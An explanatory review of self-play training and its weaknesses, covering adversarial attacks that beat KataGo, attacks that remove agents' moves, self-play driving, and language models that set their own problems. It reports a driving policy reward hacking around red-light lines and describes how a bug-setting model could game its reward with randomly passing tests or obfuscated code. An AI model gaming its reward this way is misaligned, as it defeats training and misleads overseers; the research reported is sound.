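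Suppose a win in Go counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players swap colours so that v* is zero. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against an agent then gains an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, out of a possible 1. The agent's exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, and could be higher because a better-trained opponent might win more often. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that exploitability can be calculated exactly in some small games but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. In large games, researchers instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins.

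Low exploitability doesn't guarantee big wins against weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing moves at random only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. An agent that beats strong players can also still be highly exploitable. Kong and colleagues call play superhuman if it beats people or strong programs, and perfect only if it picks an optimal move in every position. A superhuman agent can therefore make terrible moves in positions that its usual opponents never reach.

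### Training against a frozen victim

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one particular victim. Researchers freeze the victim's policy so that only the adversary learns as the two play repeatedly. AlphaStar's main exploiters were similarly trained to beat the main agents, but the main agents kept learning too and could adapt to them.

A frozen opponent is easier to learn against than one that keeps improving, because it behaves like a fixed part of the game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training exploiters to beat frozen versions of it, and found that a compact network was enough for the exploiters. They earned about one point per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, and less against later versions. Self-play evidently made Solly harder to exploit, at least for exploiters of that kind, though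 a stronger exploiter might find weaknesses they missed.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, had tried the method on simulated wrestlers and runners. The victims were agents trained by self-play for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker fell down and lay in odd positions instead of learning to block, and the runner often fell over too, without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so seeing the blocker must have disrupted it. In the wrestling game, where a player loses by falling over, the adversary settled into a stable crouch instead.

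These victims were worse than people at their tasks, and a small change in movement can make a simulated body fall. The results therefore left open whether an agent much better than any human would have similar weaknesses.

### The first attack on KataGo and the argument about scoring

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program. It had been trained with a more efficient version of AlphaZero's method, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 GPU.

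The attacker had what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output but not the weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary used a modified tree search. At its own turns, the search worked much like AlphaGo Zero's. At KataGo's turns, it sampled a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that the opponent would play as the adversary would. This let the adversary set traps that an ordinary search would reject because a good reply refutes them, as long as KataGo's network was unlikely to play that reply.

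A new network would lose nearly every game against KataGo and learn little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. The adversary also learned from lost games, because it had to predict things besides the winner, such as who would own each point on the board.

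The first adversary beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games after 20 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

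The match used Tromp-Taylor rules, which were designed for computers and count every stone still on the board as alive. KataGo got no points for empty areas that also bordered the adversary's scattered stones, so the adversary won. Under the rules people normally use, the players would agree that those stones were dead, and KataGo would win by a huge margin.

Many Go players objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues could reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and was configured to use them, so passing was a real mistake. But the objection is a good one if the question is how well KataGo understands Go. The attack also depended on KataGo barely looking ahead. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% when the adversary's search used much more compute to simulate KataGo's search as well.

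Wang and colleagues then removed the technicality by stopping KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the altered version. The change hardly weakened KataGo, which still won about 46% of its games against the original. They then trained a new adversary against the altered version.

### A ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling the last empty point next to it. The second adversary lured KataGo into connecting its stones in a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could usually have saved the ring with a few ordinary moves, but it played elsewhere until it was too late, and losing so many stones decided the game.

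For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary always used 600 visits per move, while KataGo's search varied:

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing blocked? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
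| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attack's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%, but the attack clearly still worked.

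More search helped KataGo, but far less than one might expect. Averaging many evaluations cancels errors only when the errors differ. If the network evaluates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, the average will be wrong too. The search has to follow the right line almost to the capture before it gets a correct evaluation. The adversary gained nothing from using more than 600 visits, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

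Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used for KataGo. Even with that considerable amount of computation, the adversary still lost to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo don't show that Wang and colleagues found a more efficient way to train a strong Go player. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Plain self-play handles this kind of non-transitive cycle badly.

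A copy of AlphaZero had a weakness like KataGo's. Wang and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against this copy. The exploiter won 90% of its games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move. At 800 visits, the copy was probably at least as good as a top-200 professional.

### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games on a public Go server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

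Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. People could adapt the cyclic attack to each opponent.

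These wins are the best evidence that the adversary found a general weakness, not just a sequence of moves that confused one network. They also show that an attacker may not need access to the target program, since someone can learn the method on a public program and try it on a private one.

KataGo had been available since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary players have little reason to play towards a position that their program rates as hopeless, so such a flaw can go undiscovered through years of heavy use.

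### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% against KataGo with 100,000, still by capturing a ring of stones.

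In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would work. They evaluated later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on many more cyclic positions, and two other defences they developed themselves.

One defence was to train KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then train the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeat. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in most games, as long as it used at least 16 visits per move.

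The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

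A new cyclic attack worked against every defended program:

| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The variations were small by human standards. One adversary made the ring larger and more oblong, and another kept its own group inside the ring very small. Tseng and colleagues say a person would find all the variations about equally easy to defend against.

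A "gift" adversary, trained with 6% as much computation as its victim, exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo gave away two stones in a situation where it then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbade. The attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

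The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. An adversary trained from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Training against enough attacks might eventually protect against them all, but nobody knows how many that would take.

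A later network design gave better results in a much easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers took 24 openings from the original adversary's games, each with a ring already on the board, and played each 30 times. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of these games, while ResTNet lost 24%.

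Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how exploitable it is. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer looked even safer against the original adversary, losing 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After the adversary was trained against it, the transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo won his two-stone handicap match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 by playing ordinary Go. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, values the two stones at about 17 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), published by 观察者网 and citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that he started the final game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. The 99% estimate evidently assumes play closer to perfect than a person can manage, since he had lost the first game from the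 same kind of start.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The second game lasted about 300 moves, so KataGo had at most about 50 minutes in total.

Shin tried to protect his lead by avoiding fights. In the second game he chose a long standard corner sequence that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points, though he said afterwards that at one point he had expected to lose. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

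Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo with cyclic attacks years before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it. Shin's result is still impressive because, according to 观察者网, KataGo had previously dominated professionals who received two stones, and few people expected him to win the match.

The match suggests that the best human is roughly two stones weaker than KataGo under these time limits, but three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least two of three half the time. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, won while giving a KataGo bot nine stones. The versions and conditions differed, but ordinary playing strength can't explain such a large difference in results. Results against the same kind of program can vary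 this much depending on whether the player steers the game into positions that the program evaluates incorrectly.

### Public games against OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five during its Arena event in April 2019. The agent played 7,257 competitive games and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams. By OpenAI's count, 3,140 of the agent's wins came when the human side abandoned the game. Excluding those games lowers its win rate from 99.4% to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

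Since 29 teams won 42 games, 13 of the wins went to teams that had already beaten the agent. These teams may have found a strategy that worked repeatedly, or they may have been very good. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

A weekend of public games is a tougher test than two games against OG, because many teams can try unusual ideas, but it is still a poor measure of exploitability. Players had used KataGo for about three years without finding the ring attack. The researchers who found it had a program that could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as necessary.

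A person can also find a weakness during a single game, as MaNa did in his live win over AlphaStar's camera prototype. He repeatedly used a flying transport to threaten AlphaStar's base with two powerful ground units. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army and win. A human opponent would probably have left a few defenders behind or built aircraft to shoot down the transport. But the prototype had trained only briefly, so its mistake does not show that the final AlphaStar had the same weakness.

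The final version played its ladder games anonymously, so opponents had no chance to prepare for it. This made its Grandmaster rating a fair measure of average strength, but it also protected the agent from the players most likely to exploit it. The games therefore do not establish whether players could have learned to beat it. Professionals were able to prepare for ROA-Star, and they learned to beat it more often.

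### Why self-play leaves these gaps

A copy of an agent shares its misjudgements. If KataGo's network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, so does its opponent's copy. The opponent's search therefore doesn't spend dozens of moves surrounding the ring, and neither copy loses because of the error. The random moves added during training are unlikely to help, because a successful attack needs many coordinated moves that look bad until the end. The guarantees for fictitious play avoid this problem by assuming that each player finds a best response, even if its current policy gives the necessary moves a very low probability.

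Lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because KataGo kept misjudging new rings after practising on many old ones. People who learn about the attack can recognise a ring of almost any shape, whereas the network seems to learn narrower patterns. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in a position with a ring and in one where a single different stone broke the ring. The activity was similar in the earlier layers but differed sharply in a few parts of one later layer. Training against the attack mainly changed those same parts, which is consistent with a local repair.

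Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness because changing the network's architecture did not remove it. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play isn't the only cause. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players instead of from self-play, and it still lost 70% of the games that began with a ring. Large rings under attack are presumably rare in human games too, so both kinds of training may have included too few of these positions for the networks to learn a general rule.

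A professional who lost to this trick once would also watch for it in the next game, but a frozen agent doesn't learn from the loss and can keep losing the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender as attackers adapt, but they did not test this.

Training against a wider range of opponents should also help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in Street Fighter by training a PPO exploiter against each frozen agent. An agent trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained with two-player methods, including a league. But trained exploiters and people could still find weaknesses in the two-player agents. Tseng and colleagues also suggest DeepNash's method as a candidate for Go, since it aims directly for a Nash equilibrium.

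### Taking away moves in small games

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) examines a different kind of attack on self-play agents. The attacker controls the environment rather than playing the game, and removes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses. This could represent a robot losing a motor or a program losing access to a service.

The simplest test was Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can pass or bet another chip, and a player facing a bet can call or fold. Because each decision has only two options, removing one forces the player to take the other. One learned attack made the first player call bets with the jack, which can never win, and fold the king, which can never lose.

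The victim's average result fell from about −0.02 chips per hand to −0.98 when the attacker could interfere with every decision. Kujur stresses that victims did not recover with further training, but no learning method could have helped here, because the victim had no decisions left. The forced moves just described also make the first player bet with the queen and pass with the other cards, and a perfect opponent wins an average of 7/6 of a chip per hand against them.

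The larger games are more informative because the victim usually keeps some choice. In Leduc poker, which has two betting rounds and a shared card, Kujur compared targeted removals with the same number of random ones. The victim lost 2.32 chips per hand under targeted removal and 1.03 under random removal. In a chase on a 5 × 5 grid, permanently removing the "up" move did no measurable harm because the agent could take another route. An attacker that chose which move to remove in each position lowered the average reward from +0.70 to −0.58.

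These results support the distinction between average and worst-case performance, but they don't show that self-play caused the weakness. Kujur reports that self-play made the attack more damaging. The average loss in Kuhn poker was 0.975 when both sides kept learning and 0.841 when the opponent was fixed, but the second figure has an error margin of 0.36, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

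Removing moves also changes the game. A trained Leduc agent lost 0.58 chips per hand when the removals began only after training, and 2.65 when training continued under them. The extra loss probably arose because the opponent was also learning and could exploit the forced moves. Kujur would have needed to calculate the best possible result in the altered game to find out how much of the extra loss the victim could have avoided. Removed moves cannot explain KataGo's losses, because it had every legal move available.

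## Does self-play training improve performance on other tasks?

Self-play works as a training method for many tasks, but each of the famous game agents could play only the game it had trained on. Some language models have improved on mathematics and programming tests after self-play on different material. But these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, and much of the improvement seems to come from using that knowledge better.

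### Reusing an algorithm, reusing weights, and transfer

Researchers reuse an algorithm when they use it to train a new network from scratch on a new task. AlphaZero, for example, trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. Researchers have used PPO on a wider range of tasks, including controlling simulated robots and playing Dota 2, hide-and-seek and Generals.io.

Researchers can reuse a network's trained weights as the starting point for learning another task. OpenAI did this between versions of Dota 2 with a technique called surgery, but these were all versions of one game.

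Transfer is a stronger claim than reuse of an algorithm. It means that training on one task improves performance on a task the training did not include. A chess network would show transfer if it learned shogi faster than an untrained one. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so its results don't show whether learning chess helps with shogi. The game agents are strong evidence that the algorithms can be reused, but almost no evidence of transfer.

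### Learning to drive without human examples

Driving is a harder test of the algorithm than another board game, because drivers have to cooperate as well as pursue their own goals. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy using PPO and no recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by one network with six million weights. Agents earn rewards for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and lose points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating too sharply.

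The simulator randomly sets the size of these rewards and penalties for each agent, so one copy may drive cautiously while another often runs red lights. Each agent is given only its own settings and has to cope with drivers whose priorities it can't see. This produces varied opponents with much less computation than AlphaStar's league.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a road. Cars trained on 100 million steps of experience left their lanes and crashed, while those trained on 100 billion all merged and got through.

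Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three standard benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres through artificial towns, with staged hazards such as a pedestrian running into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds reconstructed from recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the previous best result on all three, even though each earlier record holder specialised in one benchmark. It had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps but not on the real-world maps in the other two. This is impressive generalisation to new roads, but all three benchmarks test driving.

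### How close is this to real roads?

Software controlled the other vehicles in these tests. In nuPlan and Waymax, they followed variants of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Waymax's vehicles also followed paths that human drivers had taken, but the policy never encountered human drivers' reactions.

In a longer simulation, the policy drove an average of three million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But every other driver in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, with its settings chosen to prioritise safety. The Overcooked experiments showed that copies can be much easier to work with than people. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, without recognising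 them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that simulation alone cannot show how well such policies work in the physical world.

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, aiming eventually to drive in its own city, but got much worse results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a map of Tartu. The networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy. On Waymax, the better one collided in 2.2% of scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow's policy did.

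This does not refute the Apple result, because the training differed too much. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of Apple's and had 630 and 57 years of driving experience, compared with 9,500 for Apple's. They also hadn't trained on CARLA's maps. The benchmark's rules explain some of the failures too. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations, and in about 84% of them the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red.

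The other 16% were reward hacking. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line.

Copies of the policy also learned to avoid each other without following the right-of-way rule that human drivers would expect. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter.

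*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads. It addresses the problem by rewarding the policy for driving like a model trained on human data, much as AlphaStar's training penalised the agent for departing from human play.

A little human data can also reduce collisions, at least when there are few maps to train on. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused collisions with formula-driven cars in 28.9% of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered this to 16.8%, and adding three hours lowered it to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps without human data lowered it to 5.8%. More varied roads evidently helped more than human examples here, though avoiding formula-driven cars is a poor test of whether people would find the driving predictable.

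Researchers are also working on adding vision. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play directly from simulated camera images. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it uses self-play to train its driving software. A separate safety system checks the planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one, so even a good safety record would not show that the self-play policy was safe on its own.

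### A robot that plays football

Real robots have to deal with friction, delays and falls that a simulator may reproduce badly. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot learned football through 140 simulated years of games against recent versions of itself. Skild gave the policy one objective, scoring, and says the policy learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. The company then moved the policy to a real robot and filmed it playing a match.

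Skild published videos of its own demonstration but no win rate, number of games or measure of the opponent's strength, so the announcement shows that the robot could play but not how well.

It is also unclear how much existing skill the robot brought to the game. Skild started from the trained weights of S1, its general robot model, which had learned from human videos and other demonstrations. But the company says the policy could barely walk during its first few simulated months. A comparison with a network trained from random weights would show how much S1 helped. The demonstration provides no evidence about transfer to other tasks, because football was both the training task and the test.

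### A language model that sets its own problems

Language models are better suited to testing for transfer because the same network can play a game, write a program and answer a mathematics question. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. They can then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a computer can check. People usually supply the problems for this stage, but in self-play the model creates its own problems or opponents.

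In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both set and solved programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces. The solver sees some of these and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a particular output, or write a program that fits several examples. No person has to write the puzzles, and a computer checks the answers by running the code.

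The problem-setter's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

The setter earns a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right a quarter of the time, which encourages puzzles that are difficult but solvable. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one.

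Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics problems that were not part of the training. They used two base models with seven billion weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. One was a general model, and the other, called Coder, specialised in programming. These are the average scores:

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
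|---|---|---|---|
| General base model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| After Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| After training on 57,000 mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Alibaba's instruction-following version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Coder base model | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| After Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| After training on 22,000 programming problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

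The Coder model's 15.2-point improvement in mathematics is the best evidence of transfer here. Training the same base model on human-selected programming problems raised its mathematics score by only 4.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues also report that Absolute Zero achieved a higher overall score than any comparable model trained on human-selected problems. That is true of the Coder version, which scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best of those models. But that model started from the general base model, and Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from the same one, about the same as Alibaba's ordinary instruction-following version.

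Training the problem-setter to adjust the difficulty of its puzzles added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the setter to follow its instructions, the general model scored 45.4, 1.4 points lower than when both were trained. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on checkable puzzles.

### Games against a copy, played in text

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play closer to the kind that trained the game agents. A language model played noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game against itself. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and at the end of the game it received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

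Some roles are easier to win in than others, which makes the raw result misleading. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average result for that role:

advantage = result − average result for this game and role

If the first player averages +0.2, subtracting that average makes a win count as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the model eventually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests also fell.

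The main comparison was with models that had learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger language model. These are average scores on eight tests, mostly in mathematics, with some science and general knowledge:

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
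| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play outperformed imitation for all five models. The three base models improved by 8 to 10.5 points, but the two already trained to follow instructions or to reason at length improved by only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. When the opponent was a fixed language model from Google, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the learner finding weaknesses in an opponent that never changed.

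### A rerun with worse results

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, later trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with SPIRAL's published code and got much weaker results. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, the model's score fell from 50% to 45% after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. On MATH500, another mathematics test, the retrained model scored about 71%, compared with 78.2% for the original trained model.

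The fall from 50% to 45% is a difference of only two problems, so it doesn't show that self-play made the model worse. The two groups also measured different scores for the untrained model, so their tests probably differed. Feng and colleagues were promoting a competing method and trained on two GPUs instead of eight, either of which might have weakened their version of SPIRAL. Even so, their result makes a reliable ten-point gain much less certain.

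Feng and colleagues' explanation for the weak transfer is plausible. A reward for winning encourages a rule such as "King beats Queen" just as much as it encourages calculating the expected value of each choice, but only the calculation is useful in mathematics. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning during games and gave more weight to wins with general, reusable arguments. The model trained this way scored 60% on the AMC problems. But GPT-4's grades brought in knowledge from outside the games, so the improvement isn't evidence for self-play alone.

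### Breaking and repairing software

A model trained on Absolute Zero's puzzles could learn only what running small programs can show. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used real software projects instead. In their method, first released in December 2025, one model acts as both a bug-setter, which introduces bugs into a working project, and a solver, which tries to fix them.

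The bug-setter explores the project and finds out how to run its tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. It then creates a bug by deleting some code or restoring an older version, and removes or weakens tests so that the bug goes unnoticed. The solver receives the damaged project and the original versions of those tests, and has to make all the relevant tests pass. Before using a bug, the system checks that it breaks tests that passed before and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The system can also turn a solver's failed repair into a new, more complicated bug.

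Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a Meta model with 32 billion weights that had already learned from examples of programming work. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model also did better than the same starting model trained on human problem descriptions and tests for the same projects.

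These gains are large compared with the measurement error of about two points. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, while the solver had practised only on problems specified by tests, so some skill carried over to a new way of stating the task. But both tasks involve repairing software, so they are more alike than poker and mathematics.

The model did best when it kept learning both to create bugs and to repair them. A model trained only to repair bugs from an earlier self-play run did worse, and one trained only to create bugs got worse at repairing them. As in Absolute Zero, rewarding the setter for the right difficulty made little difference, and it did almost as well when rewarded for any valid bug. The setter's instructions mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes that the solver learned little from.

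### How the bug-setter can stop the learning

Wei and colleagues also point out that a clever enough bug-setter could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing. The setter's reward depends on the solver's success rate, s, over eight attempts:

reward = 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and some fail, or −0.8 if all succeed or all fail

The setter gets a reward of −1 for an invalid bug. It does best with a bug that the solver has roughly a one-in-four chance of fixing. An easier bug earns less, and the solver is too likely to fail all eight attempts at a harder one.

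A cheating setter could produce that success rate by chance. If it controlled the tests, it could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring the test to give the same result every time would not prevent this, because the setter could calculate a seemingly random number from the text of the solver's code, so that each different repair would still pass or fail by luck. If the setter couldn't change the tests, it could put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver could not find it.

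A less drastic strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, is to make one kind of problem harder and harder. For example, a setter could ask only for longer and longer multiplications. It could also combine unrelated tasks. A solver with a 60% chance of completing each of three tasks has only a 22% chance of completing all three. In both cases the setter keeps the problems at the right difficulty, but the solver eventually has nothing useful left to learn. Absolute Zero's problem-setter could do this too.

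While the solver succeeds in only some of its attempts, the two roles' average rewards almost cancel out, as in a zero-sum game, so a lack of competition is not the cause. But unlike a Go player, who can't change the rules, the bug-setter designs the problem. More training in Go explores the consequences of fixed rules and tends to produce better play, while more training here could lead the setter to find a way around the solver.

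Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities and suggest stopping self-play well before it reaches them. They recommend basing the problems on a wide range of real projects and keeping the setter close to its original instructions. This seriously limits the idea that a model could improve indefinitely by inventing its own problems, because the problems would still depend on human-written software and instructions to stay useful.

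### New skill, old skill or answer format?

A model may score higher on an unfamiliar test because it learned something new, became better at using what it already knew, or only learned to present its answers in the format the test requires.

Answer format probably explains part of the gain for base models, because pretraining does not teach them to answer in a fixed format. In SPIRAL's tests, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against a fixed language model before training, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5%. Training only on noughts and crosses raised the model's win rate in a dice game from 0.2% to 97.6%, the same as that of Alibaba's ordinary instruction-following version. Noughts and crosses teaches nothing about dice, so the model had most likely learned to state a legal move in the expected form.

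Format alone probably explains no more than about half to two-thirds of the gains on the reasoning tests. Imitating another model's games also teaches the format, and it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 from self-play. For the 8B version, the gains were 6.6 and 10.1 points. Format may explain less than these figures suggest, since the imitated games also contained good reasoning. A cleaner test would reward one copy of the model only for using the right format and compare its scores with those of the self-play model.

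To separate new skills from better use of old ones, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average success rate is 17.5% with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the 100-attempt average falls to 50%.

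*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found this pattern in Absolute Zero models with three and seven billion weights. The self-play models did better than the base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models' lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may not have removed any abilities, but the results give no sign that it added any.

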